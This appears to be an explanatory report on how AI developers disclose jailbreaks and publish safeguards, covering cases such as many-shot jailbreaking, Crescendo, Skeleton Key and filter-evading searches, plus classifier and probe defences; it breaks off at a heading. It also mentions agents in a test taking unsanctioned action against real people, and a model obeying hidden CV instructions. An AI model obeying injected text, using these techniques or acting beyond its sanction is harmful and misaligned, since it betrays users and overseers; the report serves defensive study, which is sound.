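# How AI developers publish and share what they know about jailbreaks, safeguards and containment

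## What counts as a jailbreak, a safeguard and containment

Companies that train general-purpose AI models limit what those models will do for users. A model that helps an engineer repair a program could also help a criminal break into one, so the company trains it to refuse some requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches for misuse. None of these limits works every time. Company staff, academics, hobbyists, government testers and criminals all find ways past them. Anyone honest who finds one then has to decide whom to tell: the company, its rivals (whose models may have the same weakness), a government, or everyone.

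In this report, "developers" are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several have published findings about attacks, and many have published defences. If developers share the working details of attacks, they do so privately.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Suppose a school sets up a chatbot as a homework tutor, meant to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil who words a question so that the tutor prints the whole solution has found a jailbreak. The wording may work only on that question, but if the pupil can reuse it on nearly anything in the maths book, it is a universal jailbreak. In practice, universal jailbreaks work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking.

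Xander Davies leads the team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that tests models by attacking them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he contrasts a universal jailbreak with a model saying something toxic once. He worries about a technique that keeps getting accurate, harmful information from a model through all the exchanges a long task needs.

What counts as a jailbreak is not clear-cut, because developers often block more than the harm they are worried about. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets the filters for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A technique that gets an answer to a request within this margin bypasses the filter but gives the user almost nothing, and Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak. It calls a technique "narrow harmful" if it unlocks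 one specific dangerous behaviour, and "universal" if it unlocks a whole class of them.

These labels mattered in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one, and the US government put export controls on the model three days after its launch. Anthropic classed the finding as minor because its own tests showed that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same work. The same month, a hacker claimed a separate jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well be right in both cases, but a developer that decides what its safeguards are for also has a large say in what counts as breaking them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure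 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a reputational reason to play findings down. Some cases are easy to classify, such as tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Anthropic leaves these out because it publishes those instructions anyway.

Prompt injection involves a different attacker. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The recruiter did nothing wrong and was trying to get round nothing. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security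 Centre, the NCSC, which publishes its staff under first names.)

### Safeguards and containment

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a deployed model, such as training, filters, monitoring or limits on access. The school's tutor might have a second, smaller model, called a classifier, that reads each reply before the pupil sees it and holds back finished solutions. Developers rarely rely on one measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes them stacking several, so that an attacker who gets past the training still has to get past the filters.

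Containment is the set of technical limits on what an AI agent can reach and change, whatever it tries to do. An agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer, for example by opening files, running programs or sending messages. The school could contain the tutor by letting it read the folder of exercises but giving it no account on the system that holds pupils' marks. One form of containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the agent's files, network and credentials. If the tutor runs pupils' practice programs, it could do so on a separate machine that has no internet connection, holds no passwords and is wiped by the school after each lesson.

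A safeguard limits what a user can get from a model, and containment limits what an agent can reach. Either can fail while the other holds. A pupil who jailbreaks the tutor gets an answer to question 7, but the marks are as safe as before. If the same tutor has a login to the marks system, though, an instruction hidden in an uploaded essay might get it to change a grade without any pupil asking it for something forbidden. Kumari similarly argues in *Explained*, a Business Standard article of November 2026, that if nothing restricts what a company agent with access to customer records can open or run, the damage can go well beyond a bad answer.

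David C thinks designers should put most of their effort here. They cannot count on keeping malicious text away from a model, so they should use fixed rules, outside the model, that constrain what the system can do. He likes a rule of thumb from an exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. (He calls such rules "safeguards" too. Usage in the field is loose, and a reader comparing two developers' documents has to check which meaning each one intends.)

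Containment also has to work when nobody is attacking. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, with its owner's permission. Two teachers who spend an afternoon trying to coax answers out of the tutor, at the school's request, are red-teaming it. AISI's red team does this to the most capable models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Permission separates red-teaming from an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher who does the same testing without an agreement may face legal trouble.

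### Who finds flaws and who hears about them

- Developers run the models, and only they can change the version that the public uses or the filters around it.
- Outside researchers look for flaws on their own initiative, usually with no contract and no inside access.
- Contracted testers work by arrangement with a developer, often before a model's release. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, does this for many developers. Some testing firms also publish results of their own, as in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.
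- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety and security information, under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. It has no part in mandatory incident reporting, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes clear.
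- Government institutes test models and advise. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce and tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them.

### What there is to share

Someone who knows about a flaw can share more or less of what they know. Arguments about openness often go wrong because the two sides have different amounts in mind, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds of disclosure.

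| What someone shares | In the case of the homework tutor | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Pupils can get finished answers out of this tutor | Schools choosing a tutor, regulators, makers of other tutors; a cheat learns that it is worth trying |
| The class of flaw | The filter misses answers written in words instead of figures | Makers of other tutors, who can check their own filters; a cheat with some patience |
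| The working recipe | The exact wording that gets a solution every time | The tutor's maker, who needs it to reproduce the fault; any pupil, immediately |
| The defence | A filter that catches words and figures alike | Every maker of tutors; a cheat looking for what the new filter still misses |

In July 2026, FAR.AI published knowledge that flaws exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four developers' models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A company can use these results to choose between the models without knowing how FAR.AI did it. Publishing them still carries some risk, because an attacker can also use them to choose a target. When the New York Times described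 a British test in which a model had given dangerous instructions, it agreed to leave out the model's name (The Star carried the article).

Much about the general classes of attack is already public. Kumari's article describes several families of jailbreak for newspaper readers, and the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. How much this helps an attacker depends on the target. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. An attacker who knows the class of attack therefore has little left to work out against a weakly defended model, but may need weeks of skilled work to develop a working attack against a well-defended one.

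The recipe for a jailbreak is hard to share safely, because the developer who needs it for defence needs the same details as an attacker. The NCSC and AISI advise that reports of safeguard bypasses should be easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Withholding the recipe from the public is a sensible precaution, but a developer can hardly reproduce a fault from a vague description, so withholding it from them mostly just delays the fix.

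Defences are mostly an easy case for publication. Anthropic has published the design of a two-stage filter for its Claude models. An activation probe, a small classifier that takes little compute to run and reads the model's internal numerical state instead of its text, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already run. Attackers can read such descriptions too, so a serious test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Publication weakens some defences more than others. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase, and publishing the list would save the attacker from having to guess what is on it. Disclosing that an agent has no password to the payroll system,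 by contrast, does no harm.

### Coordinated disclosure, and where models differ from software

Software security's standard compromise on publishing attack recipes is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected parties first, gives them a limited time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The agreed period of confidentiality is called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older practice as an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still tell other affected parties in private. In September 2025, the NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed efforts to apply the same approach to AI safeguards, but they left several questions open, including how to handle attacks that transfer across models. The software precedent fits AI badly in two ways.

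One question is who is affected. A bug is usually in one company's code, but a jailbreak exploits something about how language models respond to text. Rival companies build their models in similar ways, so a technique found on one model may work on others. Software products can also share a flaw when they include the same library, but the maintainers can repair the library once and everyone can install the new version. Models from different developers have no such common part, so each developer has to find out whether its own model is vulnerable and then adjust its own training and filters. A technique that works on one model may also fail on another, as the spread in FAR.AI's results suggests. A finder therefore has to test other companies' models, which may break their rules, or tell them about a problem they might not have. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes once that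 developer has a fix, the other developers learn of the attack at the same time as people who want to use it.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a fix. David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Filters and training make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that,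 within 15 prompt injection attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

The share of attempts that a jailbreak fix blocks does not by itself show whether the flaw is closed. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. How much the remaining cases help an attacker depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, monitoring may get the account closed long before the hundredth, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also wrongly flags more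 ordinary coding and debugging requests, a drawback that software patches seldom have. A developer can nearly always block more attacks by wrongly flagging more of its customers' requests, so it has to decide how many such errors to accept.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is compatible with the more pessimistic view if "fix" means stopping the reported technique and close variants of it. Test results over a longer period fit that reading. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers found a way past every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

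It is hard to decide when a disclosure embargo on a jailbreak should end. The natural time to end an embargo on a software bug is after the patch is out and users have had time to install it. For a jailbreak, the developer and the finder have to agree on how low its success rate must fall before publication, and they may not. Waiting helps even less with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot patch or recall copies people already have.

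## Which developers have published jailbreaks, and how they released them

Developers have published attacks on their own models and on each other's since at least 2023. One early release closely followed the software practice of telling the developer about a flaw and letting it issue a fix before publication. A team led by Google DeepMind found that it could get ChatGPT to reproduce several megabytes of its training data for about $200, and told OpenAI on 30 August 2023, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*. OpenAI issued a patch, and the team published on 28 November, 90 days after telling OpenAI. In the acknowledgements of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), the researchers thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw. When 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused.

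This was more a data leak than a jailbreak in the usual sense, and it was easy to handle because OpenAI ran the affected product and could change it. The jailbreaks that developers published the following year worked on several companies' models.

### Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which describes a jailbreak that worked on Anthropic's models and on those of other companies. The attack fills a very long prompt with examples of the behaviour a model should refuse. It had only recently become practical, because at the start of 2023 a model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. By the time the paper was released, some models could take in a million.

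Anthropic had briefed other developers beforehand, and had confidentially given the details to researchers at universities and competing companies. It did not name them or say how much notice they had. It then published the technical details in full and gave four reasons:

- The flaw was hard to fix, and a fix would come sooner if more researchers knew about it.
- Anthropic had already shared the details privately and wanted such sharing to become normal among developers.
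- The attack was simple and resembled known ones, so someone else would probably find it soon.
- Models did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", though future ones might, which made this a good time to work on defences.

The release also covered the defences Anthropic had tried. Limiting the length of a prompt would stop the attack completely, but every user would lose long inputs. Training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only increased the number of examples an attacker needed to get a harmful answer. Anthropic thinks the attack relies on the same ability that lets a model learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt, which may be why training did not stop the attack. Methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model reads it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic was still studying how these methods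 affected the model's usefulness and watching for variations of the attack that might evade them.

The attack has since become a standard comparison for researchers studying other attacks. The full study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), was presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two Microsoft researchers then tested the attack alongside their own in *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025). The many-shot attack succeeded on 43 of 50 harmful test tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders could evidently use the published method, and at least one major rival's model was still vulnerable when they did.

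Anthropic's fourth reason no longer holds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, starts from the premise that language models have capabilities that malicious people could use to do significant harm, particularly in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other three reasons could apply to a similar discovery today, but wrongly deciding to publish it would do more harm.

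### Microsoft's Crescendo and Skeleton Key

Microsoft researchers posted a jailbreak of their own on the same day, 2 April 2024. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described Crescendo, a conversation that leads a model by small steps to an answer it would refuse if someone asked for it outright. (Mark Russinovich is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.)

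In its post on the attack, Microsoft wrote that it had "quickly shared" the technical findings with other AI vendors so that they could check their systems, but it did not name the vendors or give dates. In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem said they had notified OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their employer, Microsoft, three months before publication, and that one of these companies had worked with them to improve its filters. They did not specify which publication. The paper had been public since April 2024, so a confidential notice makes sense only if it went out around January of that year.

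Skeleton Key followed in June 2024, when Security Boulevard covered it in *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024). The attack gets a model to accept a change to its own rules, after which the model answers forbidden requests directly. According to Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, it worked in April and May 2024 on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft told the affected vendors before publication but again gave no dates. Testing began in April, so they had at most three months' notice and probably less. Microsoft had also briefly covered the attack, under another name, in a talk at its Build conference, but does not say whether the vendors knew about it by then.

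Microsoft withheld little about either attack. It published the methods with examples and added both attacks to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems. A small company can use the toolkit to test its own chatbot without rebuilding the attacks, but someone who wants to misuse another company's chatbot can use it too.

Both releases came with defences. A filter that reads one message at a time has little to catch in Crescendo, because each message is harmless alone. Microsoft therefore gave its filters the whole conversation to read, and found that even its existing detectors, unimproved, made the attack significantly less effective. It also added a separate detection model, trained on examples of attacks, which malicious instructions to the main model do not influence. Against Skeleton Key it recommended four layers:

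- a filter on what users send;
- standing instructions that tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules;
- a filter on what the model writes;
- monitoring for repeated abuse.

Microsoft published no success rates for these defences, which makes them hard to judge. Russinovich and Salem wrote in 2025 that they knew of no defence against such multi-step jailbreaks except output filters. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier claim for its input filters, unless the two researchers meant only defences in the academic literature.

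Microsoft's next release, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), describes an attack on AI systems that trust the conversation history sent by the user's software. Microsoft published the method and a tool to reproduce it, and reported tests on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. It did not mention telling any of these companies before publication. The paper suggests that providers either store the history on their own servers, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot already did, or sign it cryptographically and reject any copy that a user has altered. Neither fix helps much with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls all of its input.

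### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The earlier tests had been too easy. Many researchers test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a generic automated attack that isn't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power. They ran several kinds of automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants.

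| Kind of defence | Example | What adaptive attacks did |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that help the model tell the user's task from outside text | Spotlighting | Success rose from as little as 1% on a fixed test to above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Success rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% |
| Separate filter models | Four detectors, including Google's Model Armor | Success above 90% against three and 71% against the fourth |
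| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76% success without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

Microsoft had announced Spotlighting in the same post as Crescendo, reporting that the technique cut the success rate of prompt injection from more than 20% to a level too low for Microsoft to detect. Both results can be right, since the later test used adaptive attacks.

MELON measures how much an attacker gains from reading about a defence, which is rare. The defence runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model still tries the same actions, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading. Knowing how the defence works raised attackers' success by 19 percentage points, but they were already succeeding three times out of four.

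These rates do not predict how often a criminal would get past a commercial product, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take, and mostly tested each defence alone. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one to the next. The researchers still think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers. They conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should attack it as hard as possible, using knowledge of its design. Even then, a failed attack does not prove that the defence is robust. Human testers should take part, because on a selected set of cases the competitors together broke every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. By this standard, Anthropic's 2% figure from 2024 is weak evidence of robustness until someone reports how the filter performs against an attacker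 who knows about it.

Nasr and colleagues published their methods and examples of successful attacks, some shortened. They acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but judged it more dangerous to let developers rely on defences that only looked strong. Before the competition, they explained its purpose and scope to the companies whose models they used. They have since taken the paper to USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference.

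### Releases in 2026

Microsoft (2026) published another attack in full in February. It uses extra training to remove a model's safety training, and it worked on all 15 open-weight language models that Microsoft tried, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because it changes the model itself, it is not strictly a jailbreak. Microsoft described the method, linked to the full paper and did not mention notifying the six companies. Notice would have achieved less than usual because the models were open-weight. Microsoft advised organisations that adapt such models to test safety again after any further training, alongside the usual tests of ability.

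Anthropic's May 2026 paper, by Zhu and colleagues, has a different purpose from its 2024 release. It measures how much worse a model performs under each of 28 jailbreaks, which came from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers. Earlier research had found that a model gives poorer answers when it also has to work through a complicated disguise of the request, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were large, a successful jailbreak would be less useful to an attacker.

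Zhu and colleagues gave Claude models multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. They worded every question in ten ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. They conclude that a developer arguing that a strong model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it much less capable. The evidence is good for question answering but weaker for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average.

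The jailbreak that did best in this study came from AISI, a government institute. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search for text that gets harmful questions past a developer's filters, knowing only whether each attempt was blocked. It worked on the filters around Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both built specific mitigations. It then withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the algorithm to make the attack harder to copy. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company had needed several weeks to reproduce it.

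The attack's weakness is the number of queries it needs, about 660,000 against Anthropic's filters and 800,000 against OpenAI's. AISI ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since judging each request alone leaves the attacker free to keep trying. Zhu and colleagues later ran the attack and found that 92–100% of harmful biology requests got past Anthropic's filter, with almost no loss in answer quality. Their test scored single exchanges, so it would not capture the effect of a defence that detects attackers by their number of attempts.

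Developers have not uniformly become more secretive since 2024. Microsoft still publishes complete methods, now including one for models that no developer can patch. But AISI withheld working details of an attack on two of the strongest filter systems in use. In 2024, Anthropic and Microsoft published working details of their attacks on leading models of the day.

### The record by developer

| Who published | Finding | Date | Were affected developers told first? | Detail released or withheld | Defence |
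|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and others | Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | Nov 2023 | OpenAI, 90 days before, as SC Media reported | Paper published after the patch | OpenAI's patch |
| Anthropic | Many-shot jailbreaking | Apr 2024 | Yes, no names given | Full technical details | Prompt filtering; 61% to 2% in one case |
| Microsoft | Crescendo | Apr 2024 | Yes; Russinovich and Salem later named five companies | Method and automated tool | Whole-conversation filter, separate detection model |
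| Microsoft | Skeleton Key | June 2024 | Yes, no dates given | Method, example and tool | Filters, instructions, monitoring |
| Microsoft | Altered conversation records | Mar 2025 | No notice mentioned | Method and tool | Server-side or signed records |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff, with others (Nasr and colleagues) | Bypasses of 12 defences | Oct 2025 | Model providers told about the competition | Methods; some examples shortened | Advice on testing |
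| Microsoft | Removal of safety training | Feb 2026 | No notice mentioned | Method and full paper | Advice to retest after training |
| Anthropic (Zhu and colleagues) | Abilities that survive 28 jailbreaks | May 2026 | Tests on Anthropic's own models | Catalogue of the jailbreaks | Advice on safety arguments |
| AISI, for comparison | Automated attack on filters | 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Some algorithm details, attack text and code withheld | Monitoring across requests; both companies added mitigations |

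The table is a selection, so a company missing from the first column may still have published jailbreaks. OpenAI appears in that column only because its staff contributed to the joint paper, but it received notice of the 2023 extraction attack, Crescendo, Skeleton Key and AISI's attack.

Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers appear in these releases as makers of the models attacked. Microsoft told Meta about Crescendo, and told Meta and Mistral, among other affected vendors, about Skeleton Key. The Chinese models (DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi) appear in Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 tests, the two releases in which it doesn't mention notifying anyone. xAI has a smaller role, in that Nasr and colleagues cite a 2025 xAI document, and another by Meta's Llama team, as examples of testing defences on a fixed set of known attacks.

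## Published defences in the model and the filters around it

A request to a strong model may pass through six layers of defence. The developer checks who is asking, and a classifier screens the request. If the request goes through, the model's safety training may still lead it to refuse, and probes monitor its internal state while it works. Another classifier screens the answer as the model generates it, and the developer can review the logs afterwards. Developers have published detailed methods for the filters, the training and the probes, but have mostly only described how they check users and review logs.

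### Access checks

The text of a request often does not show whether it is legitimate. A consultant hired by a bank to break into its network needs the same help as a thief, so Anthropic gives different people different versions of its strongest model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, for general use, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has no cyber filters, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic also planned to give a few life scientists a version with the cyber filters but without those for biology and chemistry. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic vets applicants.

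The September 2026 successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the same split. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), vetted life scientists get the looser version through a verification programme, and a similar programme for cybersecurity is due to follow. Every Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Anthropic's Claude Security product, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review.

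Checking identities is hard when a product has many users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

### The input classifier

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how to build a filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, which Anthropic trains from a written list of rules called a constitution. The work goes in this order:

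1. Staff write the rules in ordinary language, listing what to block and what to allow. In the example for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list matters because without it the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.
2. A model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model discards any accidental refusals.
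3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also reads descriptions of known techniques and invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless requests, which it gets from contractors and not from its customers' conversations.
5. Anthropic trains a language model on these examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.
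6. Staff choose the score above which the classifier blocks. They look for the setting that catches the most jailbreaks in a test set while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public collection of multi-turn chats.

Staff can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks to learn from. Anthropic also trains the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded answer as harmful.

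Meta, Google and OpenAI have released guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) does a similar job for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) takes a written policy from the user along with the text to judge, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Users can change the rules by supplying a new policy, without retraining the model. However, it is slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better on complex risks.

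According to the summary in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI filters traffic to its models in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether the text is about a high-risk topic such as biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute judges it.

### Safety training in the model

A request that passes the input filter reaches a model that has its own training to refuse. OpenAI has published two methods for this.

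*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, addresses the problem that a model receives instructions from several parties in one stream of text. It ranks the company that built the application first, then the user, then anything in web pages or tool results. The researchers generated examples in which lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, and trained the model to answer as if it had never read the conflicting part. When the two are compatible, the model learns to follow both. In tests on GPT-3.5, this improved resistance even to kinds of attack not included in the training examples, though the model also refused some harmless requests. Because the model learns the ranking through training, there is no guarantee that it will always follow it.

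*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), also from OpenAI, describes how to teach a reasoning model the text of a safety policy. The researchers gave a model the relevant part of the policy with each request and had it write out how the policy applied. Another model with the policy picked the good examples. The researchers then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained on the remaining text, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model with access to the policy scored the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests.

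Safety training seems to protect less than filters against determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their own red-teaming on four versions of the same system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and classifiers on both inputs and outputs cut it to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat biased against safety training, because the red-teamers had written their prompts to get past the classifiers. They had often reworded a question so much that even an unprotected model revealed little.

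### Activation probes

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, and normally discards them after use. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind scores each token *t* with a weighted sum, *z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *w* · *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*, where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of numbers and the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned in training.

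A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The harder problem is turning thousands of token scores into one decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies this problem using probes that check the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe averages all the token scores. That works for a short prompt, but one harmful sentence in a prompt of a million tokens hardly changes the average. In the paper's tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

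The researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Averaging limits the influence of a single odd token, and using the highest result means a short harmful passage still stands out however much harmless code surrounds it. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training a different probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much.

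Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a full language model. The system accepts the probe's score if it is clearly low or clearly high. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. To choose thresholds, the researchers weighted each kind of error by how bad they judged it to be: 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The first weight is so high because nearly all traffic is ordinary.

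These choices informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the published results do not justify relying on probes alone. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions and missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's probe watches the answer as well as the request, which creates a problem in training. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but a conversation that ends badly may begin innocently. If the probe lost marks for every token it scored as harmless in a conversation with a harmful label, it would learn to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the penalty at each position by

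*w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/τ),

where *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that score low count for little, so the probe can rate an innocent opening as innocent at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a lot, as it should, because in use a single flag stops the answer.

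On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, this probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, and together they did much better than either alone. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's words more easily than its internal state. That may be true, but we can't tell from the saved attacks, because nobody wrote them to fool this probe.

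### The output classifier

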